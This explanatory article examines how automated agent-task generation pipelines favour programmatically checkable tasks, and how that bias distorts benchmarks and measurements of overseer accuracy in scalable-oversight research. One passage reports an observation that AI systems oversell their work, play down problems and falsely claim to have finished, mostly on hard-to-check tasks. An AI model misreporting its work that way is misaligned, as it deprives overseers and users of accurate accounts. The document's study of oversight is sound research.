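# Checkability bias in automatically generated agent tasks

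## What is an automatically generated agent task, and what makes it checkable?

An agent task is a piece of work that an AI system carries out over many steps, for instance by clicking through a desktop program, editing files or running commands. Developers need many such tasks to train and measure agents, but writing them by hand is slow because someone has to think of a plausible goal, prepare the files the agent will find, and write code that decides whether the agent succeeded. Research groups have therefore begun to build generation pipelines. This software, usually built around language models, proposes, builds and filters tasks with little or no human work. Many of these pipelines keep a task only if a program can decide the outcome. Checkability bias is the difference between a task collection and the work it is meant to represent that arises when a pipeline drops, rewrites or never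 proposes uncheckable tasks.

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that produced 1,000 tasks across 33 desktop applications. In one task, the agent has to open a workbook of 20 sales records in LibreOffice Calc, a free spreadsheet program, and add two bold column headers. It then has to write a nested formula that sets the commission rate at 10% for monthly sales above 20,000, 8% for sales from 10,000 to 20,000, and 5% for lower sales. Finally, it has to compute every commission and build a second sheet with the totals and the average rate.

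Wei and colleagues write a task as a triple, τ = (x, e, c). The instruction x is the text that the agent receives. The environment set-up e is a procedure that prepares an isolated virtual desktop, here with the workbook in the right folder, which fixes the starting state s₀. The success criteria c are a list of checks on the final state s_T, the state of the desktop when the agent stops. For the sales workbook, the checks include whether cells D1 and E1 hold the bold headers, whether D2 contains a formula that gives the expected rate, and whether the copied formulas give the right values for a low, a medium and a high seller. A programmatic verifier is the code that runs such checks and returns pass or fail. An OpenComputer task has 6.9 checks on average. The agent's reward is the share of checks that pass, R = N_pass / N_total, and the run counts as a success only if all of them pass.

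A task is checkable when a person or pipeline can write c. Suppose the instruction had asked the agent to look through the same workbook and advise whether the commission scheme rewards the right people. The file, desktop and agent could stay the same, but nobody could say which cell to inspect.

Checkable tasks can also have parts that the checks don't cover. Another OpenComputer task is to create a set of linked recipe notes, with ingredients and cooking instructions, in the note-taking program Obsidian. The checks that Wei and colleagues list for it test whether the folders exist, whether the carbonara note links to the one on cacio e pepe, and whether there are exactly five notes, but not whether the carbonara recipe is any good.

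### Judging a run without the answer

An agent's attempt produces a trajectory, the record of its steps, tool calls and observations. OpenComputer's software logs a screenshot, the agent's reasoning and its action at every step. The programmatic verifier needs almost none of this, because it inspects the final state directly.

An overseer, which may be a person, a language model or a combination of the two, has to judge whether a run was good without the verifier's verdict. In ordinary use there is usually only an overseer, since few people will write seven checks for every request they make of an agent.

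To measure how good an overseer is, an experimenter needs a reference label for each run, meaning a verdict to take as true. Overseer accuracy is the share of runs on which the overseer's verdict matches the label. The overseer must not see the label, because it could copy it. It must not have access to the checking code either, because the experiment is meant to represent situations in which no such code exists, and being able to run the checker would make the overseer's problem easier.

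The reference label can come from people instead of a program. Wei and colleagues had human annotators judge 120 finished runs, then scored two automatic graders against the human verdicts. The graders were their own verifier program and a model judge, which is a language model that grades a run from its trajectory. Both used the same checklist. The verifier matched the annotators on 113 runs and the model judge on 95. In other experiments, a similar program supplies the reference labels, and people are among the graders being scored.

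### Where the experiments come from

The idea of testing overseers against a hidden standard owes much to Ajeya Cotra, who proposed it while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) asked how people could get the best work out of a model that in some sense knows more than they do, and how they could tell whether they had. Her example was health advice from GPT-3, which had been trained on a vast amount of text about illness but by default continued a prompt as a random internet user might.

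Cotra's design, which she called sandwiching, puts the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. The more capable group's judgments serve as the reference label, and the less capable group tries to reproduce them with whatever help it can get from models. For example, people who cannot code might train a model to write short functions, or people who barely know French might supervise a translator. In reply to a reader's comment, Cotra endorsed a strict version of the design, in which the experts and all their data stay out of the training process.

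Cotra aimed this at what she called fuzzy tasks, where no simple algorithm or hard-coded signal is adequate to train a model. She excluded Go because winning or losing provides such a signal. She thought a task was probably not fuzzy enough if a team could reach superhuman performance on it without collecting any human feedback or demonstrations.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first trial, which used multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and reading-comprehension questions from the QuALITY benchmark. The QuALITY stories are about 5,000 words long, and participants had five minutes per question, not enough time to read a whole story. They could question a language-model assistant that was often wrong. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and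 up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

The study was small, with five people per benchmark and 100 questions each. The team also left out the best participant from each group. On MMLU, that person scored 84% unaided, compared with 57% for the others. That score was higher than the model's best result, so it did not fit the premise that the model knows more than its overseer.

Bowman and colleagues used the benchmarks' answer keys in place of experts. They list this change as a relaxation of Cotra's design that makes a first experiment much simpler but narrows what it can show. That seems reasonable for a proof of concept. Still, a proposal about fuzzy tasks was first tested on questions that a script could mark. No generation pipeline was involved. The researchers wanted reliable reference labels that were easy to obtain, and this restricted the tasks they could use.

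### Crisp or fuzzy, easy or hard to supervise

Writers since Cotra have used "fuzzy" in slightly different senses. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, follows an essay by the alignment researcher Jan Leike in placing tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, have clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, as they do over what a research paper implies.

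How well people can judge the result is a separate matter. Bowkis and colleagues call a task hard to supervise when human judgment of the output is systematically flawed. Unlike random noise, such flaws don't average out when more judges of the same kind are added. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise by this standard. For example, almost everyone can recognize a picture of a bus, even though few people could write down what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues also consider writing fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people can give a reliable training signal for it.

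They draw the line between easy and hard only among fuzzy tasks. Nothing stops one from drawing it among crisp tasks too, and that gives four cells:

| | Easy to supervise | Hard to supervise |
|---|---|---|
| **Crisp** | Create three nested folders in a reference manager | Enter two words in adjacent spreadsheet cells, when the overseer sees only a screenshot |
| **Fuzzy** | Draw a diagram in which an arrow joins the right two boxes | Design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly |

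In an OpenComputer task for the program Zotero, the agent has to create a collection named Papers, put Vision inside it, and put Object Detection inside that. A program can confirm the result from the library's database, and a person can by opening the side panel.

In the spreadsheet case, also from Wei and colleagues, the task called for "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent cells, and the agent typed both words into one. No expert would dispute that this run failed, and code that opens the workbook detects the failure at once. But the sheet looks about right in a screenshot with thin grid lines, so a judge who relies on screenshots will tend to accept it. The same task becomes easy to supervise if the overseer can open the workbook. Whether a task is hard to supervise therefore depends on who is judging it and what they can see. Bowkis and colleagues rely on this dependence when they suggest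 experiments on tasks that a domain expert can judge but a non-expert cannot.

The arrow example comes from a limitation that Wei and colleagues report for the diagram editor Draw.io. Their verifier can often establish that the boxes, the labels and a connector exist. Without the picture, it is hard to tell whether the arrow visibly joins the two intended boxes, though a person looking at it can usually tell at a glance. Wei and colleagues kept 17 generated tasks with criteria of this sort out of the benchmark. "Fuzzy" is a slightly loose description of this task, as it is of the bus example, because experts would agree about the arrow. The task lacks a criterion that someone can turn into reliable code.

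Bowkis and colleagues give the honesty experiment as an example of work they would like agents to do. Such an experiment could run without errors, produce clean numbers and still measure something other than honesty. Reviewers who shared the designer's assumptions might well approve it.

Programmatic verifiers belong in the crisp row because they need a criterion that someone can state. They can't check every crisp task. For example, a proof in ordinary mathematical prose is crisp, but no simple script can mark it. Within the crisp row, they work in both columns, which other definitions can obscure. *Benchmarking real work*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to check whether the agent reached it. That definition is practical for people who have to grade tasks, but it merges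 the table's rows with its columns, so it doesn't separate out crisp tasks that are hard to judge. Those are the only tasks where an experimenter can get a label from a program while the overseer still has real difficulty.

### Three claims that can fail separately

The worry about checkability bias combines three claims: generation pipelines select for checkable tasks, the resulting collections differ from the work that matters, and overseer accuracy measured on those collections misleads anyone who applies it to that work.

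The published arguments for selection mostly concern benchmarks in general. According to *Benchmarking real work*, long software projects contain many fuzzy tasks, which seldom get into suites like HCAST, used by the evaluation organisation METR to estimate how long a task AI systems can complete. The post supports this only with what it calls "anecdata", that models seem to do worse on tasks that people grade by hand. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* gives a reason fuzzy tasks are left out: benchmarks have to run automatically, quickly and often, which leaves room only for clean, close-ended tasks. A pipeline could strengthen the selection, because it has to produce the checker as well as the task. It could also weaken the selection if checkers become easy enough to produce for work that no human test-writer would have had the patience to cover.

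A heavily selected collection of tasks can still be representative. If people mostly give agents checkable work, a collection of checkable tasks may resemble that work quite well. How representative it is depends largely on whether it is compared with everything people give to agents or only with the smaller part where an undetected error would be dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues place that smaller part among fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise.

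As for accuracy, a little algebra shows what the claim requires. Let p be the share of uncheckable tasks in a collection and q their share in the real work. Let a be the overseer's accuracy on checkable tasks and b its accuracy on uncheckable ones, and assume for now that a and b are the same in both places. Accuracy on the collection is (1 − p)a + pb, and accuracy on the real work is (1 − q)a + qb. The collection then overstates the overseer's accuracy by

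(q − p)(a − b).

In an invented example, a collection has no uncheckable tasks, half of the real work is uncheckable, and the overseer is right 90% of the time on checkable tasks and 70% on the rest. The accuracy estimated from the collection is 90%, but the true accuracy is 80%. The error is zero if the collection has the same share of uncheckable tasks as the real work, or if the overseer is equally good on both kinds of task. The error can also go the other way. An overseer that works from screenshots might do better on arrows in diagrams than on spreadsheet cells, and the collection would then understate its accuracy. The overseer's accuracy on uncheckable tasks, b, is hard to measure because no program can supply the labels, and a collection with no such tasks (p = 0) contains no information about it.

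The assumption that a and b carry over unchanged may also be too optimistic. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), reports that AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. He finds this mostly on larger and harder tasks, on tasks outside straightforward software engineering, and on tasks that are hard to check by program. This is one researcher's impression from using these systems, and he may be wrong about the pattern. If he is right, runs in a checkable collection contain fewer of the well-presented failures that an overseer would have to catch elsewhere.

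## Where in a generation pipeline do uncheckable tasks drop out?

A generation pipeline can propose an uncheckable task and then discard it, or never propose it at all. Anyone with the pipeline's logs can count the discarded tasks, and a few research groups have published such counts. The tasks that were never proposed may well outnumber them, but nobody can count those. Pipelines lose tasks in both ways at several points between the choice of raw material and the final audit.

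### Raw material

Some pipelines build tasks from work that people have already done. If a past code change came with tests, the task can be to make the change again, with the tests as the programmatic verifier. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) cites SWE-bench as a benchmark that derives verifiable tasks from real GitHub issues. A pipeline that accepts only changes with tests leaves out work that programmers seldom write tests for, such as clarifying a manual page or deciding to drop a feature. This work is excluded before a model proposes any tasks, so it doesn't appear in any list of rejected tasks.

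Other pipelines build a copy of some software and then write tasks for the copy. In *PhoneWorld* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent builds mock versions of real consumer apps from screenshots and recorded sessions. The pipeline builds the most visited types of page first and covers only selected rare ones. Liu and colleagues compared four mocks with the original apps over 6,442 page visits. The mocks could display the right kind of page for 97.7% of the visits but supported its functions for only 73.0%. Much of what they leave out depends on a live service. For example, a mock shop can store a message to a seller, but no seller will answer, so no task can depend on a reply. Liu and colleagues use mock apps because real ones are hard to reset, are hard to run safely at scale and seldom offer a way for a program to verify a task. Checkability is therefore one of several reasons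 why such tasks are missing.

### The proposer's instructions

In most of these pipelines a language model proposes the tasks, so the wording of its prompt matters a great deal. *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompts for SkillGenBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can turn manuals and code repositories into reusable written procedures for agents. Following these prompts, a model first proposes scenarios such as scoring systems, compliance checkers and advisory bots, and must avoid any that are "too abstract or vague to implement". It then turns each scenario into a programming task with test cases. Each task must involve a single decision or computation, and its output can have at most 15 values, with short codes like PASS and FAIL instead of sentences.

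The prompt lists a comprehensive audit report as one example of a bad task. A compliance officer who works from the same manual might need such a report, but the task never becomes a candidate, so it can't appear among the rejected candidates.

Zhou and colleagues give a sensible reason for this restriction. An exact comparison of long passages measures whether the agent can reproduce a string, but the benchmark is supposed to measure knowledge of the document. The restriction follows from the grader and is weak evidence of which tasks the team would have liked to include. The benchmark also contains some looser tasks, such as redrawing a photograph in the style of a given painting, where the team compares the output with a reference image.

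Uncheckable tasks can also drop out at the prompt, when a pipeline asks only for tasks that a program can verify. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had a coding agent rebuild 149 websites, then prompted language models to write program-verifiable tasks for them, each with a validation program. They report 7,400 tasks, about 50 per site. One task, on a copy of an apartment-listing site, is to sort the listings for Columbus, Ohio, by price and give the name and minimum rent of the first. Someone looking for a home would more likely ask which apartment was worth a visit. Given that prompt, the models probably proposed few uncheckable tasks.

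Wei and colleagues tried to avoid this in OpenComputer, the pipeline for desktop applications. Their verifier for each application has an average of 17.7 endpoints, which are queries that code can run against the program's state, such as whether a given tag exists in a photo library. The model that proposes tasks works from realistic user goals and isn't given the list of endpoints. Wei and colleagues say they did this to get diverse tasks and to avoid fitting the benchmark to whatever was already easy to check.

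The pipeline then applies two filters to the proposed goals. One rejects goals that are too short, too linear or trivial, and the other rejects goals for which the pipeline would struggle to generate coherent files. The pipeline then matches each remaining goal against the verifier. If an existing endpoint can check the result, the task stays. If the result can be inspected but no endpoint covers it, a coding agent writes and tests a new one. This step saves tasks that a pipeline with a fixed set of checks would have dropped.

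The safeguard weakens in later rounds. Wei and colleagues periodically review each application's tasks by feature, look for missing or repetitive workflows, and prioritize gaps where tasks can be reliably verified. The new candidates go through the same stages as the old ones, but their subjects have already been chosen with checkability in mind. A feature that is hard to verify could remain without tasks through any number of reviews. Wei and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,000 tasks came from these reviews, so the size of the effect is unclear.

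The filter for coherent files might also disproportionately remove tasks that require judgment, though this is more speculative. A task that asks which of a hundred emails deserve a careful reply needs a hundred believable emails with some history between the correspondents, and these are much harder to produce than a spreadsheet of invented sales records.

### Writing the check with the task, or before it

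In PhoneWorld, the pipeline writes each task together with its verifier. Liu and colleagues define the verdict on a trajectory ξ as

V_q(ξ) = v_q(y_T, m_T) ∈ {0, 1},

where y_T is the agent's final answer, if there is one, and m_T is the app's stored state when the agent stops. The verifier v_q either compares the answer with a known value or looks in the database for records that satisfy some condition. By design, every success condition must be observable in one of those two places. "Put two of these in my cart" passes easily, because the cart records the item and the quantity. "Find something my mother would like" leaves a row in the same database, but the row doesn't record whether she would like it. The pipeline would have to name the present or forgo the task.

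AutoGym goes further and settles the solution before the environment exists. Noronha and colleagues start from a blueprint that specifies which facts lead to the answer, which records will mislead the agent and what counts as success. Software then creates the tables to match. They argue that if a model writes the question first, someone has to work out the correct outcome afterwards, using either expensive human annotation or model judges that score inconsistently.

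The paper's worked example shows how a task's wording can hide that its answer is checkable. A procurement manager writes that something seems off about last week's favorable report on his Asia-Pacific suppliers and asks whether they are "actually hitting the mark this quarter". To answer, the agent has to filter a delivery log down to 96 deliveries, find that 78 of them (81.25%) arrived on time, and compare this with a 90% target in a policy table. A second policy, with an 85% target, applies to a different measure and is included as a trap. The request is vague because of a setting, here 0.8, that controls how many of the relevant values the question leaves out. Someone estimating the share of fuzzy tasks from the instructions alone would probably count this one, although experts who had the tables would agree on the answer.

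AutoGym also includes a validation pass, which checks, among other things, that the environment does not allow another equally defensible outcome. This requirement is nearly the definition of a crisp task. Open-ended parts of a task can still pass if the blueprint supplies facts to grade them against, and a model then does some of the grading.

*CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual order almost completely. Its tasks span several services, such as a trip in which the restaurant booking depends on the flight's arrival time, the hotel's location and the traveler's preferences. The pipeline samples a combination of tools, states an objective for it, then plans and executes a series of tool calls. It derives the instruction and the verification rules from a successful run. Every instruction therefore describes something that a known series of calls has already achieved,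 and the traveler's preferences have to be definite enough for a rule to test. The pipeline has no obvious way to produce a task whose good outcomes nobody can specify in advance.

When the verifier comes first, the pipeline produces few uncheckable candidates to reject later, so a high acceptance rate is partly due to the order of the steps.

### Turning a vague goal into a definite one

Pipelines often repair a task that fails a check. In SkillGenBench, a model scores each candidate on eight qualities, including how testable its outputs are. Long free-form messages and recommendations score between 0.0 and 0.2 for testability, while numbers, yes-or-no values and short codes score 0.8 or more. A candidate that fails goes to a second prompt with instructions for rewriting it.

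One example in that prompt is a tool that advises a writer to paraphrase a passage. The rewritten tool returns a risk level of HIGH, a code for excessive similarity, and the amount by which the passage exceeds the limit. The rules in the source document still matter, and the new version may be a better test of whether the agent has understood them. But an overseer judges the new output by comparing three values, whereas judging the original would have meant considering whether the advice was good.

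Under Zhou and colleagues' rules, a rewritten task keeps its identification number, so comparing the number of candidate tasks with the number that survive would show no loss. Rewriting might therefore account for a good deal of checkability bias without adding to the list of discarded tasks.

### Replay and solvability filters

Many pipelines test whether a task can be done before keeping it. In *HERA*, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026) study whether agents stop when a task is impossible, so they need to know which tasks are possible. One model proposes a task and another tries it with the ordinary tools. They keep only tasks that the second model completes and the environment validates. For a CrossEnv task, the pipeline resets the services and replays the reference run, which must pass every rule. An agent then attempts the task five times independently and must succeed at least twice.

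These filters are meant to catch broken tasks, but "succeed" here means that the verifier accepted the result. Suppose an agent does a somewhat open-ended task well in four attempts out of five, and the verifier recognizes only a quarter of the good results because it expects one particular solution. Each attempt then passes with probability p = 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least two passes in five is

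1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴ ≈ 0.26.

For a crisp task that the agent does equally well, with a verifier that recognizes every good result, p is 0.8 and its chance of being kept is 0.99. The pipeline would keep the crisp task almost four times as often and would record difficulty as the reason for rejecting the other task. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is general.

AutoGym shows how much a repair and validation stage can change a collection of tasks. Noronha and colleagues generated 350 candidate office tasks at demanding settings. Before repair, about 200 of them (57%) were hard for the model Claude Opus 4.6, meaning that its mean score was below 0.30, and 105 were easy. After three rounds of repair, 280 tasks remained, of which 109 (39%) were hard and about 143 were easy. The researchers attribute the change to the repair of defects in environments, answers and verifiers that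 had made tasks look difficult, and human inspectors checked every task that was kept. This explanation probably accounts for most of the change. However, a task with several good answers and a narrow verifier produces the same low scores as a broken task, and the usual repair is to narrow the task.

Difficulty filters could also favor fuzzy tasks. SkillGenBench sends a task back if a strong model passes at least 20% of the time without the source material, or at least 50% of the time with it. If models find crisp tasks easier, as many people suspect, this filter will send crisp tasks back more often. But it can only help fuzzy tasks that reach it, and the prompts have already steered the proposer away from most fuzzy tasks.

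### The final audit

Human review is usually the last step. Zhou and colleagues inspected 678 candidate tasks by hand and kept 187, or 27.6%. A task had to meet five criteria: moderate difficulty, a clear specification, quantitative evaluability, sufficient test coverage, and tests that are consistent and leak no answers. They list open-ended subjective judgment as the typical reason a task fails the quantitative evaluability criterion.

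Zhou and colleagues don't break down the 491 dropped tasks by criterion, so the number that failed for subjectivity could be anything from none to all of them. A missing edge case or a leaked answer was also enough to fail a task, and they sent repairable tasks back for revision. The number that failed for subjectivity was probably small, because the prompts had already ruled out reports, long text and vague scenarios. Some fuzzy tasks may also have failed under the clear specification criterion, which covers "vague target behavior".

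OpenComputer's last check is narrower. Wei and colleagues kept 17 tasks out of the benchmark, each with at least one criterion that code could not fully verify. They wanted the benchmark to stay auditable and reproducible, and they plan to release the 17 separately for research on graders that combine code with visual judgment. The difficulties they describe concern arrows, alignment and layout. None involves advice or writing quality, which suggests that such tasks had either been dropped earlier or never been generated.

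A single uncheckable criterion is enough to exclude a whole task, so large tasks are more likely to be excluded. If 5% of criteria were uncheckable and they were distributed at random, a task with 7 criteria would have a 30% chance of exclusion, and a task with 30 criteria would have a 79% chance. Real criteria aren't distributed at random, so these figures only indicate the direction of the effect. Work that takes days is likely to include something that requires judgment, and a pipeline with this rule would have to drop the task or leave that part unchecked.

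### The case for rejecting subjective tasks

Descriptions of pipelines mostly assume that checkable tasks are preferable, without arguing for it. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) does argue for it, with examples from Terminal Bench, a set of difficult command-line tasks for agents. Volunteers wrote those tasks by hand, so the essay is about human authors, but it gives the same rule, which is to reject tasks where grading is subjective, such as "make this game more fun".

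The main reason is that a benchmark score has to be meaningful. Bercovich wants a verifier that almost always catches errors and accepts correct solutions, and that doesn't fail by accident in hundreds of reruns. A rough test for the instruction is that if two experts each wrote a verifier from it, any solution that passed one should pass the other.

Bercovich complains that many tasks seem hard only because they are ambiguous, and become trivial once someone specifies them properly. Some task authors start with a prompt that works and delete words until the agent fails. If adding one disputed fact makes a very hard task very easy, the task was testing whether the agent knew that fact. Using models as judges doesn't remove the need for clear criteria. One model judge rated an instruction insufficient because a test assumed that a person was less than three meters tall.

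Bercovich wants instructions to be short and broad, because that is how people talk to agents, and wants the verifier to accept every reasonable approach. When the verifier can't, the task author has to tighten the instruction, which Bercovich says is usually simpler than changing the verifier because verifiers are the hard part. Human authors therefore face the same pressure toward definite goals that SkillGenBench applies through its rewriting prompt.

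This case seems strong for a benchmark that ranks agents. A researcher scoring overseers has even more reason to want clean labels, because an error in the label counts as an error by the overseer. But the two-expert test in effect requires every task to be crisp. Bercovich also requires each task to be realistic, something a professional would recognize as part of the job. A collection can meet both requirements and still leave out every part of that professional's job on which two experts would differ.

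### Retention rates and short discard lists

Simple arithmetic connects the rates at which a pipeline keeps tasks with the mix it ends up with. Let N_c and N_f be the numbers of crisp and fuzzy candidates, and r_c and r_f the shares of each that survive. The odds of fuzzy to crisp after filtering are

(N_f r_f) / (N_c r_c) = (N_f / N_c) × (r_f / r_c),

which is the odds before filtering times the ratio of the retention rates. Take 1,000 candidates, of which 40% are fuzzy, and suppose the pipeline keeps 50% of the crisp ones and 5% of the fuzzy ones. That leaves 300 crisp tasks and 20 fuzzy ones. The fuzzy share has fallen from 40% to 6.25%.

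The ratios multiply across stages. Three filters that each keep fuzzy tasks at half the rate of crisp ones don't look severe individually, but together they cut the ratio of fuzzy to crisp tasks to an eighth of its original value, so a 40% share of fuzzy tasks falls to 7.7%.

Rewriting needs separate treatment because a rewritten task stays in the collection but changes from fuzzy to crisp. Suppose that in the same example the pipeline keeps 20 of the 400 fuzzy tasks as they are, turns 180 into crisp tasks and drops the other 200. Half of the fuzzy candidates survive in some form, the same proportion as for the crisp ones, so the acceptance rates look equal. But only 20 of the 500 tasks in the collection (4%) are fuzzy.

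The published counts differ greatly. One is for Agent World Model, an earlier pipeline that Noronha and colleagues ran for comparison and reviewed by hand.

| Pipeline | Candidates | Kept | Share kept | Grounds for exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenComputer, last check only | 1,017 | 1,000 | 98% | At least one criterion that code cannot fully verify |
| AutoGym, dates and schedules | 100 | 92 | 92% | Still defective after repair |
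| AutoGym, office work, easier settings | 350 | 297 | 85% | Inconsistent or unverifiable after repair |
| AutoGym, office work, harder settings | 350 | 280 | 80% | Inconsistent or unverifiable after repair |
| Agent World Model | 300 | 217 | 72% | Faulty verifier or inconsistent environment |
| SkillGenBench, manual audit | 678 | 187 | 28% | Any of five criteria |

The number of fuzzy tasks a filter discards is N_f(1 − r_f), which is small if the filter is lenient or if few fuzzy tasks reach it. Seventeen discards could come from a filter that kept 95% of 340 fuzzy candidates, leaving 323 in the collection, or from one that kept none of 17. The last two columns therefore don't rank the pipelines by selectivity, and OpenComputer may not be the least selective.

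OpenComputer is in the second position, because its rule excludes every task with a criterion that code can't verify. The figure of 17 therefore means that about 1.7% of the tasks at that point had such a criterion. The figure covers only criteria that the pipeline wrote down, so even the recipe notes in Obsidian count as fully checkable.

One explanation for the 1.7% is that nearly everything people want from desktop programs is checkable, once a coding agent can add endpoints as needed. This is more plausible here than for the other pipelines because the proposer didn't see the endpoints. Another explanation is that the proposer and the early filters had already excluded most uncheckable goals. How strongly they favored checkable goals depends on the true share of real requests that are uncheckable. If that share is 1.7%, they didn't favor them at all. If it is 5%, uncheckable goals got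 through at about a third of the rate of checkable ones, and if it is 40%, at about one fortieth.

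## How far do generated collections differ from the work people give to agents?

Measuring how strongly a pipeline favors checkable tasks requires comparing its tasks with the work they should represent. Researchers have used two standards for that work, the jobs people hold and the requests people send to AI systems. Existing collections look much more lopsided when compared with jobs than with requests.

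### Agent benchmarks and the labor market

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, a US government database that breaks jobs into tasks and activities. They built two trees from O\*NET. One sorts work by domain, from 23 job families down to single duties such as preparing journal entries, and the other by skill, with 41 fine-grained activities such as "getting information".

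A language model then read each task's instruction and picked every branch that the task touched. Human annotators agreed with about nine in ten of its classifications. Many benchmarks contain similar tasks, so the team sampled tasks in batches of five and stopped when new batches added little coverage. This left 10,288 tasks. When the team replayed the stopping rule on TravelPlanner, which has 1,000 tasks, sampling stopped after eight on average.

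The sampled tasks are overwhelmingly from the "computer and mathematical" job family, which Wang and colleagues put at 7.6% of US employment. Other families hardly appear, even though most of their work is digital. Management work is 88% digital but accounts for 1.4% of benchmark examples. For architecture and engineering the figures are 71% and 0.7%, and for legal work they are 70% and 0.3%. The benchmarks also concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. They cover very little interaction with other people, which is part of nearly every job.

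These shares depend on which benchmarks the team chose. Most of the large benchmarks contribute about 300 tasks each, whatever their full size, and the list includes three related coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and two of its offshoots.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to generated tasks, because Wang and colleagues don't sort the benchmarks by origin and name only one, ColBench, as automatically synthesized. ColBench has 20,020 tasks, more than a quarter of the total, but only 860 of them are in the sample. It covers 48.8% of the skills, and only GDPval and TheAgentCompany, whose tasks people wrote, cover more. Wang and colleagues do, however, criticize the individual tasks in many synthesized benchmarks for involving few domains and few steps. A pipeline can apparently produce tasks about many jobs while each task captures only a simplified piece of one. The annotators disagreed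 most about ColBench and GAIA because their tasks often don't make clear what kind of work they belong to, so some of ColBench's breadth may come from unreliable classification.

The O\*NET categories also don't measure checkability. Some legal tasks have a definite answer, such as finding the filing deadline in a court order, and some software tasks don't, such as deciding whether to drop a feature. Wang and colleagues suggest that benchmark authors favor domains with "easily verifiable rewards", which is plausible, but they didn't label any tasks by how verifiable they were.

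### What people ask agents to do

Employment may be the wrong standard, because people don't give work to agents in proportion to how many humans do it. Four sources from 2026 describe actual use, but they count different things. Stein's *How are AI agents used?* (2026) classifies 177,436 tools on public servers for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. The other three are from Anthropic. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about a million individual tool calls through the company's programming interface (API). The *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) matches use of Claude models to occupations. *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) classifies 1.2 million sessions with an agent meant for office work.

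| Measure | Share that is software work |
|---|---|
| Downloads of agent tools | 90% |
| Published agent tools | 67% |
| Tool calls through Anthropic's API | Nearly 50% |
| Claude use, matched to occupations | About 30% |
| Claude Cowork sessions, including infrastructure work | 15.7% |
| US employment | 4% (Anthropic) or 7.6% (Wang and colleagues) |

Most of these counts overstate or understate software's share. Stein's download figures come from two registries that programmers use, and a download doesn't show that an agent ever called the tool. Anthropic points out that sampling by tool call overstates software because a coding agent edits files repeatedly. The Cowork figures understate it because developers mostly use a sister product, Claude Code. It isn't clear why the two employment figures differ, since both use the same federal statistics.

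Even the lowest estimate of software's share of usage is about twice the higher estimate of its share of employment, so a heavy emphasis on software looks much less strange when compared with usage. Management and legal work are still underrepresented, though by less than in the comparison with employment. Management makes up 4% of Claude sessions and legal and compliance work 1.3% of Cowork sessions, roughly three to four times their shares of the benchmark examples. The categories don't match exactly, so these ratios are rough.

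The Cowork data are the closest match for OpenComputer, the desktop pipeline in which only 1.7% of tasks at the last check had a criterion that code couldn't fully verify. Business operations is the largest category of Cowork sessions, at 33.4%. It includes reconciling spreadsheets, which a program can check, and condensing scattered updates into one report, where someone has to decide which updates matter. Content creation, such as proposals and slide decks, makes up another 16.4%. If all of the content creation and nothing else were uncheckable, uncheckable goals would have reached OpenComputer's last check at about one eleventh the rate of checkable ones. This estimate is rough because OpenComputer's count covers only the criteria that the pipeline wrote down.

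Two sources give some data on how vague people's requests are. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model rate 249,834 conversations from Claude's chat website for precision, on a scale that starts at 1 for vague, high-level goals. The most common score was 2 and the average was 2.74. These were chats, not agent sessions, and the team checked each rating scheme by hand on only ten conversations, revising the prompt until the model agreed with them on all ten. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped itself, 13% of the time it was to clarify a vague or incomplete request. This doesn't measure what share of all requests were vague.

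Vagueness might matter more for agents than for chatbots because the user has fewer chances to correct the result along the way. According to the Anthropic index, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. But a vague request can still be checkable, like the procurement manager's question in AutoGym.

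The mix of work is also changing. Over seven months of Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, the share spent on debugging fell by nearly half, while the shares spent on running code, analyzing data and writing documents grew. Debugging often comes with tests that show whether the fix worked, but written documents usually have no such tests. A collection that matched last year's use could therefore have too many checkable tasks for this year's, even if the pipeline was unbiased at the time.

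### How much of the gap does checkability explain?

At least three other causes could produce the same mismatch. First, the people who build benchmarks are mostly programmers, who can judge whether a coding task is realistic but may not be able to judge a legal one. Second, code is easy to get, whereas contracts and management correspondence are usually confidential, and a negotiation task needs someone to negotiate with. Third, the usage figures suggest that customer demand is concentrated in software.

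These causes are hard to separate because software has all of them. A public code repository supplies the problem, the environment and often the tests, so comparing software with everything else can't show which cause matters. Wang and colleagues' result for architecture and engineering is slight evidence against checkability as the full explanation. Much engineering work ends in a calculation or a drawing that someone can test against a specification, yet it is almost as rare in the benchmarks as legal work.

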